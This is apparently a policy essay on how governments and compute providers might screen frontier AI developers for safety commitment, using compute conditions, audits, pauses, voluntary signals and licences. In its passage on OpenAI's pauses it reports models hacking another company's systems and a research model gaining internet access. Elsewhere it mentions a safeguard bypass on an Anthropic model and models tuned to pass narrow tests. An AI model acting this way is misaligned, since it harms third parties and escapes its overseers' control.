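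A committed developer may also want compute badly, if it believes the world will be safer with it in the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The list includes the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A committed developer that believes this would accept strict conditions to get ahead, but a developer that only wanted to win could say the same.

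### A fixed share of compute for safety

Requiring the developer to spend compute to meet the condition avoids part of this problem, because a developer that is desperate for compute also suffers more from giving it up. But the condition has to cover all of the developer's compute, not just what the giver supplies. Suppose two developers each have 100 units. The committed one spends 20 on safety. The uncommitted one spends 5 on safety and wants as much as possible for capability work, which makes its models more powerful.

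| Offer | Committed: capability, safety | Uncommitted: capability, safety |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 80, 20 | 95, 5 |
| 20 units, all for safety | 96, 24 | 100, 20 |
| 20 units, if 22% of all compute goes to safety | 94, 26 | Refuses: 95, 5 |

If the giver earmarks only its own 20 units, the uncommitted developer accepts and moves the 5 units it was spending on safety to capability. Fungibility let governments divert aid for clinics in the same way. A requirement covering all 120 units would leave the uncommitted developer with less for capability than it had before, so it would refuse. The committed developer would end up with more for both safety and capability.

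The test weakens if the uncommitted developer can pass off capability work as safety research. If it can disguise 10 units, the required share must exceed 29% to keep it out. If it can disguise 20, the share must exceed 37.5%, which leaves the committed developer with less compute for capability work than it had without the grant.

A developer can also take the compute for safety from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer that begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. It can raise the safety share to 14.8% by taking compute only from customers and still reach every level of capability on the original date. The condition then costs the developer revenue but doesn't slow it relative to competitors, and a company with patient investors may hardly mind the lost revenue.

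AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) closes this route by combining two minimums, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capability. It proposes regulating all frontier companies this way, but a giver could attach the same terms to a subsidy. An uncommitted developer would find these terms very hard to accept, but so might a committed one if its rivals were free to spend half their compute on capability.

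Measuring a safety share is difficult even when the company cooperates. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability. A less scrupulous company could count it as safety and report a larger share for the same work. Gan points out that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and that Anthropic manages its compute as one pool, not by individual workload.

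It also matters what the share is measured against. According to Gan, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of that was research, 6% of research compute would be only a little over 4% of the total. Similarly, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. If a company's compute doubled every year, that amount would be just over 1% of its stock by the end.

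Even perfect labels would not solve the problem, because genuine safety research can make models more capable. Gan compared a regulator that had to fix compute shares in advance with one that knew how safety research worked. With a small budget, the first regulator's lack of knowledge raised catastrophe risk by at most 0.15 percentage points when safety work did not advance capability, but by up to 5.9 points when it did. Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and that the developer has no aims of its own, but a giver trying to screen developers can't assume either.

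AI Futures Project suggests making developers publish the code and results from their safety compute, so that no one has to judge whether a project is for safety or capabilities. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals, so it would have less reason to pass that research off as safety work. Publication may also make the safety work less useful, since researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best models so as not to reveal how they work. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions and starts with a minimum of perhaps 5%.

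Auditors could also look for disguised work. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a basic system, in which companies log each workload and its purpose, would fail if companies wanted to cheat. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of all compute, the share needed to keep out the uncommitted developer in the illustration would rise from 21% to about 27%, which the committed developer could easily accept.

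Some work could be classified as either safety or capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, say that no definition can draw the line perfectly and prefer to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little. That makes sense for their purpose of slowing AI down. As a test of commitment, it would penalise developers whose safety research needs capable models, including some of those most serious about safety.

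### Outside access

A giver could instead require a developer to let independent researchers examine its models, data and staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar exchange, in which companies tell the government about the AI systems they use internally and get access to energy and help with security. A developer that is hiding dangerous practices has more to lose from inspection than one that is not. But inspection also exposes trade secrets, which a careful company values as much as a careless one does.

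A company can reduce that second cost by keeping the right to redact what an evaluator publishes, but the public then sees less of the evidence. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sensitive internal data and interviews with Anthropic researchers for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

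Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones.

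METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That right matters more for screening than whether the public sees every detail. A giver could let developers withhold technical secrets from publication as long as the evaluators saw them and could publish their conclusions freely. Careful developers would then lose little by accepting, while careless ones would still risk a damaging verdict.

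Which developers offer evaluators access, and when, is also evidence of their commitment to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) announces plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If access became a condition of cheap compute, more companies would offer it, but the offer would be weaker evidence of each company's commitment, and evaluators would have to rely more on what they found.

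### A binding pause

A developer could also agree to stop training if certain dangers appear. A committed developer would want to stop anyway, but an uncommitted one may also agree if it thinks the dangers are unlikely, because it then expects to lose little. Suppose stopping would mean a loss of 30 and the compute on offer is worth 5. A developer that wouldn't stop without the agreement expects to lose 1.5 if it puts the chance of having to stop at 5%, so it signs. If it puts the chance at 40%, it expects to lose 12 and refuses.

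It might not have done so, even if it cares a great deal about safety, because a less careful rival could overtake it while it waited. A giver can reduce this problem by offering the same agreement to all the leading developers and making it apply only if they all accept. The giver also has to be able to enforce the agreement. Withholding further compute gives it some leverage, but not over a developer with enough chips of its own.

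AI Futures Project proposes a form of pause that outsiders could check relatively easily, in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. Companies would keep earning money, so this would cost them less than leaving their chips idle. They could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data in advance. An uncommitted developer that did this might lose very little by pausing, especially if it expected the pause to be short.

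### Signals that developers choose for themselves

A giver can also watch what developers do voluntarily. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers can express that their work is good for society, from published principles to independent audits. A statement of good intentions is weak evidence unless the developers who make it reliably behave differently from those who don't. Choosing better signals poses a dilemma, according to Rosenstock, because companies can send easy ones without changing what they do, while a company that sends demanding ones may lose to competitors that don't.

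Voluntary pledges can get developers out of the dilemma if breaking a pledge is penalised. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers in which ignoring safety makes a developer faster but may cause a disaster in which it loses everything. In the main example, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. If the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, both would be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads because each can gain by it. At a risk of 50%, the paper's formulas give two careful developers a payoff of about 51 each per round. A careless developer facing a careful one gets 76, and two careless ones get 38.5 each.

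Before the race, the developers can promise each other to be careful. The promise applies only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it is punished. A developer that wants to take risks can refuse to promise without penalty, so it doesn't have to lie. In one version, punishment reduces the speed of a developer that breaks its promise from 1.5 to 0.5, while the careful developer that punishes it slows from 1 to 0.7 and can still win. If punishing also reduces the careful developer's speed by 1, that developer stops moving, which is a reason to have an outside body do the punishing. Han and colleagues found that promises backed by sanctions led to good outcomes across the range of risks they studied, including low risks, where punishing all unsafe development would have done harm.

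Their result requires that someone notice when a developer breaks its promise and that the punishment outweigh the gain from cheating. Many actual pledges fail to meet one or both conditions. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence that relies on internal teams, board committees and independent auditors. Gan notes that it sets aside no compute for safety research. A company can sign without giving up any capability work, so signing is weak evidence of commitment.

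*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can bear a sunk cost at the start, such as building facilities to test its models, or an instalment cost over time, such as allowing regular verification. It can also bear a reducible cost, which it takes on at the start but can earn back later, for example if investing in models that are easier to understand leads to a better product.

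A giver should probably trust these signals to different degrees. A company that makes a public promise loses something only if it breaks the promise and people react. A sunk cost shows that the company could afford it and cared at the time. A company can stop paying an instalment cost in any month, so continued payment is better evidence of what it wants now. A reducible cost is the hardest to interpret, because a company that expects to earn the money back may be making an ordinary investment.

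One of Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's examples of a costly signal is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she wrote this, so she was not praising her own company. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up an early lead in a very large market. But most people outside the industry didn't know about the delay, so it could not reassure them.

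AI itself makes some of this evidence easier to produce, as it does for the job applicants in Vaccari's model. Suppose being taken for an able applicant is worth 10 units of effort, and employers have time only for supervised trials that would take a weak applicant 6. To stand out, an able applicant must also submit written work that would take a weak one another 4. If each unit of quality takes a weak applicant 2 units of effort, two units of quality are enough. If AI lowers this to 0.5, eight are needed, and an able applicant who writes without AI has to put in four times as much effort on the written work.

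In the intermediate case between full separation and full pooling, some weak applicants imitate the able ones and the rest reveal that they are weak. If employers had time for trials that would cost a weak applicant 10, nobody would need to produce better written work to stand out.

Safety frameworks, risk reports and the long documents that companies publish with new models could lose value as evidence of a commitment to safety, because any company with a capable model can now produce hundreds of careful-sounding pages with little effort. Those pages may still contain useful facts, but their length and polish are weaker evidence than they used to be. Time that outside evaluators spend with a company's models and staff is harder to fake, and there are few qualified evaluators.

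### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic's best-known promise was its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West, who helps lead a research group critical of the AI industry, described it as a pledge to stop building AI tools if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* attributes the change to competition in its title. The new policy fits this explanation because it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every company should have to do.

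An uncommitted company would drop such a promise as soon as it became inconvenient, but a committed one might also drop it if it thought that stopping alone would let less careful companies take the lead. The decision is therefore weak evidence about which kind of company Anthropic is, but strong evidence about how reliable its promises are. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that people had based important decisions on, and calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A giver that had supplied compute in return for the old policy would have had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

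Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that it will accept a loss. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company lost military business as a result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), an appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. A California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

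A company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the government's terms, but there are other explanations for Anthropic's refusal. Its employees and customers might have objected if it had agreed, and it may not have expected so harsh a response. The refusal shows what the company was prepared to lose at the time, which may be less than it ended up losing. The dispute was also about how a government may use AI, and a company could feel strongly about surveillance and still take risks in a race to build systems that might escape human control.

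Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the dispute in reply to Calvin's complaints. He also listed other sacrifices, including delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sacrificed a lot, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each decision. The decisions are harder to explain away together than individually, since each would need a different hidden motive. But Calvin's list of complaints is also long, and includes heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research and a draft bill that would override parts of state law.

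OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) that OpenAI stopped some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents this pause as a safety measure.

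Stopping the most important work at a frontier company for 11 days is expensive, and rivals did not have to do the same. But after its software broke into another company's systems, a company that cared little about safety might also have stopped to find out why, avoid lawsuits, protect its secrets or head off regulation. The pauses would be stronger evidence of a commitment to safety if OpenAI had stopped because of a danger that nobody outside could have discovered and that threatened the public more than the company.

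The changes OpenAI made afterwards may be more revealing. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. These measures are closer to instalment costs, because they slow the company's work long after the incident has left the news. If OpenAI keeps them when a rival is about to overtake it, that will be stronger evidence of its priorities than the pauses are.

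On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's dropped commitment to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. These groups may have signed for different reasons. Most signatories also gave up little by signing, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence than the conduct the statement describes.

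ETV Bharat reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on slowing down. Critics see this as hypocrisy, while the company believes it cannot end the race by itself. A developer might well race while its rivals were racing, whether or not it was committed to safety.

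An offer that removed the excuse of competition would help to distinguish committed developers from uncommitted ones. A giver could offer compute to all the leading developers on condition that each halve its capability research and admit auditors. No developer would be bound until all had signed. A developer that was racing only because the others were would have a strong reason to accept. An uncommitted developer that was losing the race might also accept, because the agreement would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. Acceptance would therefore be the strongest evidence of commitment when it came from the leader.

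## Licences for frontier AI developers

Besides compute, a frontier developer needs to be able to sell its products, and a government can make that conditional too. A regulator grants a licence only to applicants that meet its requirements. Licensing lets the regulator reject bad applicants, and it can also discourage them from applying. If applying is expensive and a developer knows that its model will probably fail the test, it saves money by staying out of the market.

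### Why drug companies do not test everything

The idea comes from drug approval. A company often knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works, and has to pay for the trial that tests it. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) points out that the regulator's standard of evidence affects which drugs companies put forward. If the regulator accepts weaker evidence, companies have a reason to run more trials of drugs that are unlikely to work.

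A 5% chance of passing by luck deters a company from testing a drug it knows is useless only if approval isn't worth too much. Suppose a trial costs $10 million. If approval is worth $100 million, testing the useless drug brings in $5 million on average, less than the trial costs, so the company doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the trial brings in $50 million on average, so the company gains by running it. To deter the company, the regulator would have to cut the chance of a lucky pass to 1%, the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval.

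A stricter standard also rejects more drugs that work. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models a regulator that must balance this error against approving drugs that don't work, while companies decide whether to apply. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends Bates and colleagues' approach to experiments that change as results come in. AI evaluators also often choose the next test after seeing how a model did on the last one.

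### An entry fee and a test

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI developers whose models a regulator can test but not inspect. A developer pays an entry fee, C, and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets in advance the highest price the developer can charge after each possible test result. No licence allows a price above R, which is larger than C. The developer's type is the pattern of results its model tends to produce.

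The menu has to meet two requirements:

- Obedience: no licence on the menu lets a non-compliant developer expect to earn more than the fee.
- Feasibility: every compliant developer can find a licence from which it expects to earn more than the fee.

If the menu meets both, compliant developers enter and non-compliant ones stay out, which is a separating outcome.

The simplest licence is worth a fixed amount to a developer that passes and nothing to one that fails. Suppose the fee is 1 and a pass is worth 1.25. A developer then enters if its chance of passing is above 1/1.25, or 80%. In the last column of the table, the fee is replaced by a deposit of 5, which the regulator returns to developers that pass.

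| Developer | Chance of passing | Expected value of applying | Gain after a fee of 1 | Gain with a deposit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 95% | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Non-compliant | 60% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Non-compliant, tuned to the test | 85% | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The fee takes most of what a compliant developer would have gained from its licence. The deposit sets the same 80% cut-off and costs a compliant developer much less on average, but the developer has to raise four times the value of a pass before it can apply. A small company might not be able to borrow that much.

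Either payment has to grow with the value of the market. If access to customers is worth $10 billion and applying costs $10 million, a developer expects to gain by applying whenever its chance of passing is above 0.1%. Deterring developers whose chance is below 80% would require a fee of $8 billion. A regulator that could not charge anything close to that would need a test that non-compliant models almost never pass.

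The fee also has to apply to every attempt. If one fee covered two independent attempts, the developer with a 60% chance of passing each one would have an 84% chance of passing at least once, so it would enter.

### Rules that no licence can enforce

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu meeting both requirements exists exactly when the set of non-compliant result patterns is closed and convex. The set is convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. It is closed if a model exactly on the boundary counts as non-compliant, so a rule must require a score above 80%, for example, rather than at least 80%.

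Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 80% of dangerous biology requests and more than 80% of dangerous hacking requests. Model A refuses 95% of the biology requests and 70% of the hacking requests, and Model B does the reverse, so neither meets the rule. But if the developer sends each request to A or B at random, its service refuses 82.5% of each kind and meets the rule. Neither model has become safer, and someone who keeps resending a hacking request will soon reach Model A.

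The regulator cannot solve this by changing what licences are worth. A licence's expected value to the mixture is the average of its expected values to A and B, so if it is worth more than the fee to the mixture, it is also worth more than the fee to A or B. The regulator therefore cannot make entry worthwhile for the mixture, which complies with the rule, without also making it worthwhile for at least one non-compliant model. This conflict cannot arise when the non-compliant set is closed and convex, because a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, then separates any compliant developer from all the non-compliant ones. The regulator can design a licence that is worth more than the fee only on that developer's side of the line.

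Checklists often fail for this reason. Each requirement may define a convex set of non-compliant models, but a developer is non-compliant if it fails any one requirement, and the union of these sets is usually not convex. Rules about how well a model serves the worst-served group of users have the same problem.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a regulator banned three patterns of results, such as one outcome occurring 30% of the time and two others 35% each. A developer that mixed the three patterns equally produced each outcome a third of the time. This matched none of the banned patterns, so it got a profitable licence. When the regulator also banned every mixture of the three, the developer opted out.

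The drawback of banning mixtures is that the regulator would also have to exclude a single model that refused 82.5% of both kinds of request, because it would produce the same results as the mixture of A and B. The regulator could instead replace the checklist with an average. If the rule required an average refusal rate above 85%, A, B and the mixture would all fail. But a model that refused every biology request and only 75% of hacking requests would pass, because its strength in one area would offset its weakness in the other.

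With enough test data, the problem may be smaller in practice than the theorem implies. If the regulator tests 2,000 requests of each kind, it can estimate each refusal rate to within about 2 percentage points and require models to pass on both. Models A and B would almost never pass. The compliant developers that stayed out would mainly be those only just above both limits. The mixture would usually pass, so the regulator would still have to decide whether to allow such a service.

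Developers can also bet on their own test results. Suppose a developer stakes its fee on the claim that its model refuses more than 80% of dangerous requests. Each refusal multiplies the stake by 1.2, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. On average, each request leaves the stake unchanged if the model refuses exactly 80%, raises it by 15% if the model refuses 95%, and lowers it by 10% if the model refuses 70%. The licence is worth the final stake, up to the limit. A non-compliant developer cannot expect to profit however it bets, so the regulator does not need a list of every kind of unsafe model.

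Singh and colleagues tested a related design on models that identify birds in photographs. Most waterbirds in the training pictures were on water, so a carelessly trained model learned to recognise the background instead of the bird. The fee was 15 and the limit 250. The licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the limit, while the carelessly trained model never earned back its fee.

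### What passing the test reveals

The third developer in the table enters because it has tuned its model to the test. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers can pass narrow tests while their models keep harmful abilities. A regulator that sees only the results cannot tell whether a model has become safer or just better at the test. The regulator can keep some questions secret and change them often, but this makes it harder for a compliant developer to predict whether it will pass.

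Even a perfect test measures the model, not the developer's motives. An uncommitted developer can pass by buying an excellent safety filter, and a committed one can fail because its methods do not work. This may not matter to a regulator that cares only about the model it has tested, but it should matter if the developer can weaken the safeguards after getting the licence, or if much of the danger comes from models the developer never releases. A company that uses its best model only to speed up its own research loses nothing if it has no licence to sell that model.

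The screen also relies on developers judging their chances of passing correctly. If the developer with a 60% chance believes it has a 90% chance, it will enter. Singh and colleagues assume that developers care only about their average gain, but the compliant developer in the table risks a 5% chance of losing its whole fee for an average gain of 0.19, and a cautious company might decline. Like an offer of cheap compute, a licence could therefore attract overconfident developers and put off careful ones.

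### How a low standard can reduce safety

A requirement can also reduce safety if the regulator imposes it on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for uses such as medical screening. Both can make the product safer, and they share its revenue.

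Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the companies split the revenue equally, and contributing x units of safety costs a company x². (These numbers are illustrative, and in the full model the companies bargain over the split.)

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
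| Specialist must bring the product to 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without regulation, the developer contributes 1 because the specialist would not make up for a smaller contribution. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 1.6, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. Any standard between 1.5 and 2 has this effect, and a lower one changes nothing.

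Safety requirements on both frontier developers and specialist companies can make both better off, because each gains from the other's safety work but neither would do the extra work alone. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules for specialists backfire in a wide range of settings. Licensing only the companies that build medical or legal products would therefore be risky if it let frontier developers leave safety to those companies.

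### Fines that a company cannot pay

Letting every developer sell and punishing those that cause harm works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $1 billion would remove the risk. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, so it is worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it skips the precaution. A larger fine would make no difference, whereas a licence can require the precaution before any harm occurs.

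Licences have a corresponding weakness, because much of the cost of testing and audits is the same for a small company as for a large one. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $5 billion spends 0.4% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $40 million spends half, so the condition selects for size. Singh and colleagues warn that their mechanism could strengthen large incumbents in this way. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but they then learn nothing about those developers.

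### Permission before release, or duties afterwards

Most current US measures let developers release models without permission and impose duties that authorities enforce afterwards.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does a developer need permission to release a model? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | It must at least submit the model for government testing first | Take part in the testing programme |
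| FRONTIER Act | House bill | No | Safety framework, audits and incident reports; the largest developers also hire a licensed verifier |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Shared privately with members of Congress | No | Testing, safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Safety framework; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, but large developers must register | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
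| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Federal voluntary scheme | In use | No | Whatever companies have promised |

The first bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to a licence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before release.

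The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* describes SB 53 as a transparency measure that applies only to companies with highly capable models. New York State Senate text similarly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation, and the act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. An uncommitted developer has little reason to leave the market over these rules, so a regulator can infer almost nothing about a developer's commitment from its presence. The published frameworks and incident reports may still be useful, particularly if auditors check them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that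 Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### Licensing the verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill would license private verifiers rather than developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, each "very large" developer would have to hire a verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

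This standard would pass Singh and colleagues' test, because if each of two models has risks that outweigh its benefits, so does any mixture of them. But a verifier would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of a disaster that no test has ever produced, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

Verifiers also need a reason to check thoroughly. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a market of private regulators and warn governments against paying them only when they catch unsafe companies. Suppose a thorough check costs a verifier 1 and each catch earns it 3. Companies that see their verifier is thorough will behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses 1. A careless verifier loses nothing. If the government instead pays 3 unless it later finds that the verifier missed something, the thorough verifier earns 2. The careless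 one earns less than that as long as the government discovers more than a third of its misses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles this second scheme. Under the Act, a verifier loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate precautions. It can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer failed to act. But officials have to find the failures, and they should do so before one causes a catastrophe. Developers would also be the verifiers' customers, so a verifier known to be strict might lose business to lenient rivals before anyone discovered that those rivals were missing problems.

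The definition of a very large developer misses companies that spend heavily on AI but have little revenue. A company must have had both revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years. For the lower tier, which has to publish a safety framework and undergo audits, the figures are $50 million and $1 billion. A company could therefore spend $20 billion of investors' money on a powerful model and fall outside both tiers, if it sold almost nothing and had no affiliates with revenue. Such a company might be among the most dangerous, since it would have no customers to lose. Anthropic's policy framework avoids this by covering developers of very large models that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

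*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out another problem with coverage. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less compute, the law would not cover those models.

### Who has to prove what

In a drug trial, the regulator assumes that a drug does not work until the company shows otherwise. Singh and colleagues' licences put the same burden of proof on AI developers, whereas the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill put it on the government when it wants to stop a model. Inconclusive evidence therefore keeps a model off the market under the licences but not under the bills.

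Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a risk of helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Developers that violated an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

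Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold for harm but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it can stop a model. No other federal agency could do so. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz objects that it would override state laws without creating a very strong federal standard, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the company would revise that part, and that the draft translated existing proposals and did not include everything the company wanted.

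Neither bill would do much to deter a non-compliant developer from entering the market, since it could keep selling until somebody proved that disaster was close. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of independent verifiers, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The US government has already restricted access to frontier models without either bill. On Friday 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export control law to order the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for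 everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Earlier US controls on AI had mostly restricted chips and equipment.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could do the same things. Two days earlier, it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Its objection is consistent with that call, because a company can want a regulator to have this power and also want published standards and written evidence.

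The US government lifted the export controls on 30 June. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added more safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that a few days earlier, the government had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

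The suspension may have made Fable 5 safer, but it was a poor screen. Developers who would fail a test can't decide to stay out if nobody has told them what the test is. Anthropic also said that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses. If that is right and the government demanded perfect resistance, every developer would fail and officials would not learn which were more careful.

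Unpredictable licence withdrawals can also drive away compliant developers. Suppose the compliant developer in the earlier illustration, which has a 95% chance of passing, sees a further 20% chance that officials will cancel its licence for political reasons before it earns anything. Its chance of keeping a licence falls to 76%, which gives an expected value of 0.95, so it no longer pays the fee of 1. The developer that has tuned its model to the test still enters if it has friends in government and can ignore this risk.

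### Should frontier developers need a licence?

The best argument for a licence is that some harms are too large for fines to deter and too sudden for a government to prove in advance. A developer also knows far more about its model than officials do, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the risk when the evidence is unclear. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that private audits alone are not enough.

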